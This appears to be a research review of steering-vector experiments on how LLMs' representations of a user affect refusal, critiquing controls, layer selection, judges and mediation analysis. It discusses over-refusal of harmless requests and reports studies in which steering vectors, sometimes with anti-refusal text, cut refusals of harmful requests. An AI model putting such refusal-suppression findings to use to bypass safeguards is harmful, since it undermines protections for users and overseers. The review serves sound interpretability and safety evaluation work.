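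A reasonable test for any gap in refusal rates is whether the information about the user changes the likely consequences of answering. A teenager's age changes them when the question is about alcohol, but support for the Chargers doesn't, and neither does a conservative outlook when the question is an ordinary political one. A mental health condition could be relevant to a question about medication, but it is hard to see why it should stop an agent from carrying out a harmless task.

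Even when the user's situation is relevant, refusal may be the wrong response. In *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), child safety experts evaluated chatbots' answers to young people. They thought a refusal could confirm a young person's belief that no help was available. The paper warns that benchmarks that reward high refusal rates may encourage behaviour the experts considered harmful, and proposes judging an answer by whether it would leave the user better or worse off. When a chatbot has too little information about the user to judge this, asking is often more reliable than guessing from their writing style.

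## What can make a steering result misleading?

Most of the causal evidence about user representations and refusal comes from steering. Adding a vector may change the refusal rate for reasons other than the user representation. The vector might have disturbed the model in general or changed something other than its representation of the user. The effect might also come from how the researchers chose their settings or scored the answers. Even a result without these problems would not show how much the user representation affects refusal when real users differ. Swapping the representation between two conversations could measure this, but nobody seems to have done so for refusal.

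### Any large disturbance may weaken refusal

A vector can lower refusals without carrying any information about the user. Whether a model refuses depends heavily on the first few words of its answer, and *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that vectors built for harmless purposes can make refusal phrases less likely there. A random vector could do the same. If a model already refuses 98% of requests, a random vector can raise that rate by at most two percentage points but can lower it by much more.

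Steering with random vectors of equal length gives an idea of how much disturbing the model changes its behavior, whatever the vector represents. When Holmov and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B, random vectors lowered refusals nearly a third as much as the intent vector did, so disturbance alone could account for that share of the intent vector's effect.

Uncertain answers seem to be the easiest to disturb. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steered three models toward answering "don't know" to factual questions. On questions where a model gave wrong and inconsistent answers, this raised the share of "don't know" answers by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, compared with 7, 9 and 1 for random directions. With stronger steering, random directions also changed inconsistent answers far more often than consistent ones. If refusals behave the same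 way, random steering should affect borderline requests most. The persona experiment on Llama 2 used many borderline requests but no random vectors.

A steering result can also mislead when it is compared with too few random vectors. Holmov and colleagues used three in their refusal test. If a user vector were no different from a random one, it would have the largest effect of the four a quarter of the time. With 19 random vectors, this chance would fall to 1 in 20. The intent vector's 25-point lead over the random average is large, but three vectors give only a rough idea of how much random effects vary.

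A random vector may also be too weak a control. It is almost at right angles to any given direction, so most of its length lies in directions the model may hardly use, whereas a vector computed from real text lies along directions in which activations vary. A stricter control would be the difference in activations between two arbitrary groups of ordinary conversations, scaled to the same length as the steering vector. Vectors for irrelevant traits, such as gender or a preference for coffee, serve a similar purpose.

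### Activations that no conversation produces

Steering can also push activations outside the range that text produces, and the model's behaviour there may be weak evidence of how it behaves with real users. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) notes that steering disrupts the normal distribution of activations and makes a model's text less fluent.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under mild assumptions about how the model was initialised and trained, a steered activation has zero probability of exactly matching one produced by any prompt up to a given length. There are finitely many such prompts, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space. Even if someone chooses a vector that forces a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ at the next. They also searched for matching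 prompts on three open models and found none.

They conclude that a successful steering experiment doesn't show that a user could get the same behaviour through a prompt. This is a useful warning, but the theorem doesn't help us decide which steering results to distrust, because it applies to any vector, however short, and so doesn't distinguish small changes from large ones. Two different activations can also lead to the same answer, so a prompt might still produce the behaviour without reproducing the steered activation.

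The distance an edit moves the activation is more informative. Holmov and colleagues tested edits to Llama's beliefs with vectors between 0.16 and 1.91 times the average length of an activation, but they don't give the relative length for the refusal test. A simple check would compare the edited activation with those of real users. In a hypothetical case where real users score between −3 and 3 for selfishness and steering produces a score of 12, the result may not describe a very selfish user.

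Steering's effect may also change abruptly with its strength. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that activations lie in "basins", regions where the model tends to correct small disturbances. When a model refuses a harmful request, many tokens also have a second, shallower basin in the direction away from refusal. A weak push might do almost nothing, while a slightly stronger one moves the activation into the second basin. An experiment at a single strength could therefore miss the effect or exaggerate how sensitive the model is. Researchers can avoid this by plotting the refusal rate against strength, for both the user vector and random vectors.

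Some studies set an explicit limit on disruption. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) measured how much steering changed a model's next-token predictions on harmless instructions and discarded any setting with an average KL divergence above 0.1. Sadeghi and Becker scaled directions to have the same side effect on neutral text instead of the same length, which seems fairer because some directions disrupt a model more than others of the same length. As they point out, though, directions matched this way may still cause unequal disruption elsewhere.

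### Vectors that change several traits

A steering vector usually changes more than the trait it is named for. Editing how Llama represented one attribute of the user often changed its answers about other attributes. Steering a safety behaviour can also change other behaviours. Siu and colleagues used five methods to reduce refusals, false statements or bias in three small models, then measured the effects on nine areas of behaviour. Suppressing refusals often made the models worse at commonsense moral judgments, by up to 26%. Steering against false statements shifted the models' political leaning by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left.

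Vectors with no obvious connection to refusal can change it too. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models towards traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness, then gave them 100 harmful requests. The share that received an unsafe answer typically changed by less than 15 percentage points. When the researchers also added text designed to prevent refusals, the largest changes were an increase of 57 points and a decrease of 50. Subtracting the selfish vector in Llama 2 produced 14 extra answers to 100 requests, so an effect of that size isn't unusual even for traits that have nothing to do with the user. The comparison is rough, because the models and requests were different.

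In five of the six models, a vector's cosine with the refusal direction predicted its effect, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95. The smallest model showed no such relationship. Removing each vector's component along the refusal direction reduced the effects. Li and colleagues conclude that a vector's geometry matters more for safety than its meaning.

For user vectors, however, this overlap can have two causes. The model may really be more cautious with selfish users, in which case a good selfish vector should overlap with the refusal direction, or the vector may have picked up some refusal by accident. Removing the overlap shows how much of the effect depends on the refusal direction, but not why the overlap was there. It may also leave some of the effect in place, since *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* describes earlier work in which it did not fully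 restore a model's safety. If researchers project out the user vector itself at the layer where they added it, they only undo their own edit.

Sentence-completion tests about the assistant and the user's neighbour, as well as the user, would help to show what else a vector changes.

### Choosing the settings on the test requests

Researchers usually try several layers and strengths before reporting a result. If they choose the best setting using the same requests as the final test, that setting's score will be partly due to luck.

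Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried 18 layers and chose the one with the highest response rate. Choosing this way can make a vector look effective when it isn't. Suppose a vector has no effect and the model answers 40% of requests whatever the layer. On 100 requests, the measured rate has a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the highest of 18 independent measurements would be about 49% on average, which looks like a 9-point effect. The real bias was probably much smaller, because the measurements weren't independent: every layer was tested on the same requests. But the selfish vector's 14-point lead is small enough that the bias still matters.

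Choosing the layer and strength on data separate from the test data solves this problem. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) tries combinations of layer and strength on a validation set and applies only the best one to the test set. Siu and colleagues also chose both settings on validation data. Holmov and colleagues chose their layer by how well they could read and edit beliefs on held-out training data. Because they didn't use refusals to choose it, the choice can't have favoured a layer where refusals happened to fall. However, they don't explain how they chose the strength for the refusal test.

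If researchers tune the strength of a user vector and then use that strength for random control vectors, the comparison favours the user vector. They should tune the strength of the control vectors too. In their tests of belief editing, Holmov and colleagues tried the same strengths for every method, including random steering, and reported the best result for each.

### Averages that hide reversals

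A vector can work on average and still have the opposite effect on many inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested this on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits and behaviours, using Llama 2 7B chat and Qwen 1.5 14B chat. For each question, they measured how strongly the model favoured the answer that showed the trait:

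preference = score of the answer with the trait − score of the other answer

They repeated this at seven steering strengths and fitted a straight line to the results for each question. A positive slope means that steering worked on that question, and a negative slope means that it backfired. On several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half of the questions.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. Vectors often worked better when the answer with the trait was "Yes" rather than "No", or when it was labelled with a particular letter, even though the researchers had balanced both features when building the vectors. The persona vectors for Llama 2 may depend even more on the format, because "Yes" was always the answer that fitted the persona.

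These are multiple-choice results, and nobody seems to have published the same analysis for user vectors and refusals. But a refusal rate can also hide reversals. Suppose a model answers 39 of 100 requests without steering and 53 with it. Steering might have turned 14 refusals into answers and changed nothing else, or it might have turned 30 refusals into answers and 16 answers into refusals. The second result would be hard to explain as greater trust in the user, because greater trust shouldn't cause 16 new refusals.

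Ghandeharioun and colleagues argue that their persona vectors work consistently. When they counted a request as answered if steering at any layer produced an answer, success was only 4% higher on average than at layer 13 alone. This suggests that other layers added few new answers. It doesn't show whether steering also caused new refusals, which would require counting changes both from refusal to answer and from answer to refusal.

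Researchers can partly predict whether a vector will be reliable. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 of these multiple-choice datasets and found that vectors tended to be more reliable when the differences between individual pairs of training examples pointed in similar directions, and when the activations with and without the trait were well separated along the vector. Researchers can easily check both for a user vector before testing any refusals.

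Braun also found that seven ways of writing the training prompts produced vectors that pointed in different directions but performed similarly, so there may be no single "selfish vector". If several vectors for the same trait changed refusals by similar amounts, the result would be less likely to depend on the wording of one set of questions.

### Directions that read well but steer poorly

The direction that best predicts a user attribute may be a poor one for changing it. Suppose an activation has just two numbers. The first averages 2 points higher for users the model represents as lawbreakers than for those it represents as law-abiding, and the second averages 1 point higher. Within each group, the first number has a variance of 4 and the second has a variance of 0.25.

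The mean difference is (2, 1). When the two numbers vary independently within each group, the best linear probe divides each entry by the variance of the corresponding number, which gives (0.5, 4). This probe relies mainly on the second number because it is less noisy. The probe separates the groups by 2.2 standard deviations, compared with 1.2 for the mean difference.

Suppose that only the first number affects refusals. A step of length 1 along the probe's direction raises that number by 0.12, while an equal step along the mean difference raises it by 0.89, so the better probe is about seven times less effective for steering.

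Sadeghi and Becker compared a whole range of directions between these two:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the mean difference, Σ describes how activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. Increasing λ moves the direction from close to the best probe to close to the mean difference. The researchers scaled every direction to length 1.

In tests of truthfulness and sentiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was in all six combinations. For truthfulness, the best probe changed the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the mean difference, so the mismatch between the best probe and the best steering direction doesn't always matter in practice.

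The study didn't include user attributes, but its result is consistent with the Harvard dashboard, where the more accurate probes were worse for steering. If steering along a probe's direction leaves refusals unchanged, the model may still use the attribute. High probe accuracy also doesn't guarantee that the model uses the attribute, especially if a classifier that only counts words does equally well.

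### Judges that count garbled text as an answer

Garbled text lowers the refusal rate, and it can inflate the response rate if a judge counts it as willingness to answer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues can't rule this out, because they excluded incoherent responses when they compared the judge with human raters.

Suppose steering turns 16 of 100 refusals into gibberish, and the judge labels 8 of those outputs as willing. The response rate rises by 8 percentage points, although the model hasn't helped with any more requests.

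A separate category for incoherent responses avoids most of this problem. The judge in Li and colleagues' study could label a response safe, jailbroken or non-comprehensible. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) instead scores coherence separately from refusal. Before steering, Qwen3.5-27B refused all 313 requests from StrongREJECT, and every response passed the coherence threshold. Reporting the refusal and coherence rates after steering too would show whether a model had become more willing to answer or only less coherent.

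### Mediation: swapping only the user representation

Even if a vector passes all these checks, steering with it shows only that changing the user representation can affect refusals. To measure how much the representation contributes to refusals when the user changes, we need a mediation analysis.

Let d be the description of the user in the prompt, and M(d) the user representation that the model forms from it. Let Y(d, m) be the refusal rate when the prompt contains description d but researchers set the user representation to m. The request is always the same. If a is the locksmith's apprentice and b is the burglar, we can define three effects:

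total effect = Y(b, M(b)) − Y(a, M(a))

transplant effect = Y(a, M(b)) − Y(a, M(a))

remaining effect = Y(b, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a))

Researchers measure the total effect by changing the description from the apprentice's to the burglar's and letting the model process it normally. They measure the transplant effect by keeping the apprentice's description but inserting the representation from the burglar's conversation. They measure the remaining effect by using the burglar's description but holding the representation at its value from the apprentice's conversation. Statisticians call the last two effects the natural indirect effect and the natural direct effect, respectively.

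These refusal rates are invented:

| Description in the prompt | Apprentice's representation | Burglar's representation |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice | 30% | 50% |
| Burglar | 45% | 70% |

The total effect is 70 − 30 = 40 points. The transplant effect is 50 − 30 = 20 points, and the remaining effect is 45 − 30 = 15 points. The last two add up to only 35 points because the representation matters more when the description agrees with it. Changing the representation raises refusals by 20 points under the apprentice's description and by 25 under the burglar's. The user representation accounts for 50% to 63% of the total effect, depending on which description we hold fixed.

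If the transplant effect were 40 and the remaining effect 0, the description would cause the whole difference through whatever the researchers had transplanted. If the two values were swapped, the description would have to work in some other way, perhaps through the word "burglary".

Ordinary steering doesn't measure any of these effects, because it sets the representation to a value that depends on the chosen strength, not to M(b). Strong steering might raise the refusal rate for the apprentice by 60 points, from 30% to 90%, even though describing the user as a burglar raises it by only 40 points. In Llama 2, the unlawful vector reduced the number of answers by about a quarter as much as the unlawful statements did. We can't conclude that a quarter of the statements' effect runs through the user representation, because nobody checked whether the vector and the statements produced the same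 representation.

Garg mentions such swaps, known as interchange interventions, as a way to test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. For refusal, researchers would need pairs of natural conversations with different users but the same final request. The read and write maps that Holmov and colleagues trained could then provide the edit:

new h = h_a + B(A·h_b − A·h_a)

Here h_a and h_b are the activations at the same token of the request in the apprentice's and the burglar's conversations. A extracts the user representation from an activation, and B maps it back. The two conversations determine the size of the edit, so there is no steering strength to choose. But applying A to the edited activation would give exactly the burglar's representation only if AB were the identity matrix, so researchers would have to check the result. Their transfers of user vectors between models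 tested beliefs, not refusals.

Three problems could still distort the result:

- Later layers can use attention to look back at the original description and rebuild the old representation. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the edit in later layers and at every token after the description.
- If the edit misses part of the user representation, the transplant effect will be too small and the remaining effect too large.
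- If the edit also carries over the conversation's topic or the judged harm of the request, the transplant effect will be too large.

A transplant can also disturb the model, because the new user representation may not fit the rest of the activation. Swapping representations between two apprentices' conversations would measure this disturbance. In the invented example, such a swap should leave the refusal rate near 30%. If the rate fell to 25%, that would show that swapping alone can change it by 5 points. The neighbour control would work here too. If a representation from a conversation about a burglar next door raised refusals as much as the original transplant did, the edit would be transferring the topic.

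### Controls in the two main experiments

The table compares the refusal experiments by Ghandeharioun and colleagues (Llama 2) and Holmov and colleagues (Llama-3.1).

| Control | Llama 2 experiment (2024) | Llama-3.1 experiment (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors of equal length | None | Three |
| Vector for an irrelevant trait | Coffee preference | Gender |
| Check that the inferred user changed | Yes, with a true-or-false sentence | Yes, with multiple-choice questions |
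| Effects on the model's other beliefs about the user | Not reported | Measured |
| Layer chosen without the test requests | Apparently not | Yes |
| Strength chosen without the test requests | No tuning reported | Not stated |
| Gains and losses counted separately | No | No |
| Separate category for incoherent answers | No | No |
| Harmless requests included | Nine or ten | None |
| Refusal direction removed from the user vector | No | No |
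| User representation transplanted or held fixed | No | Not for refusal |
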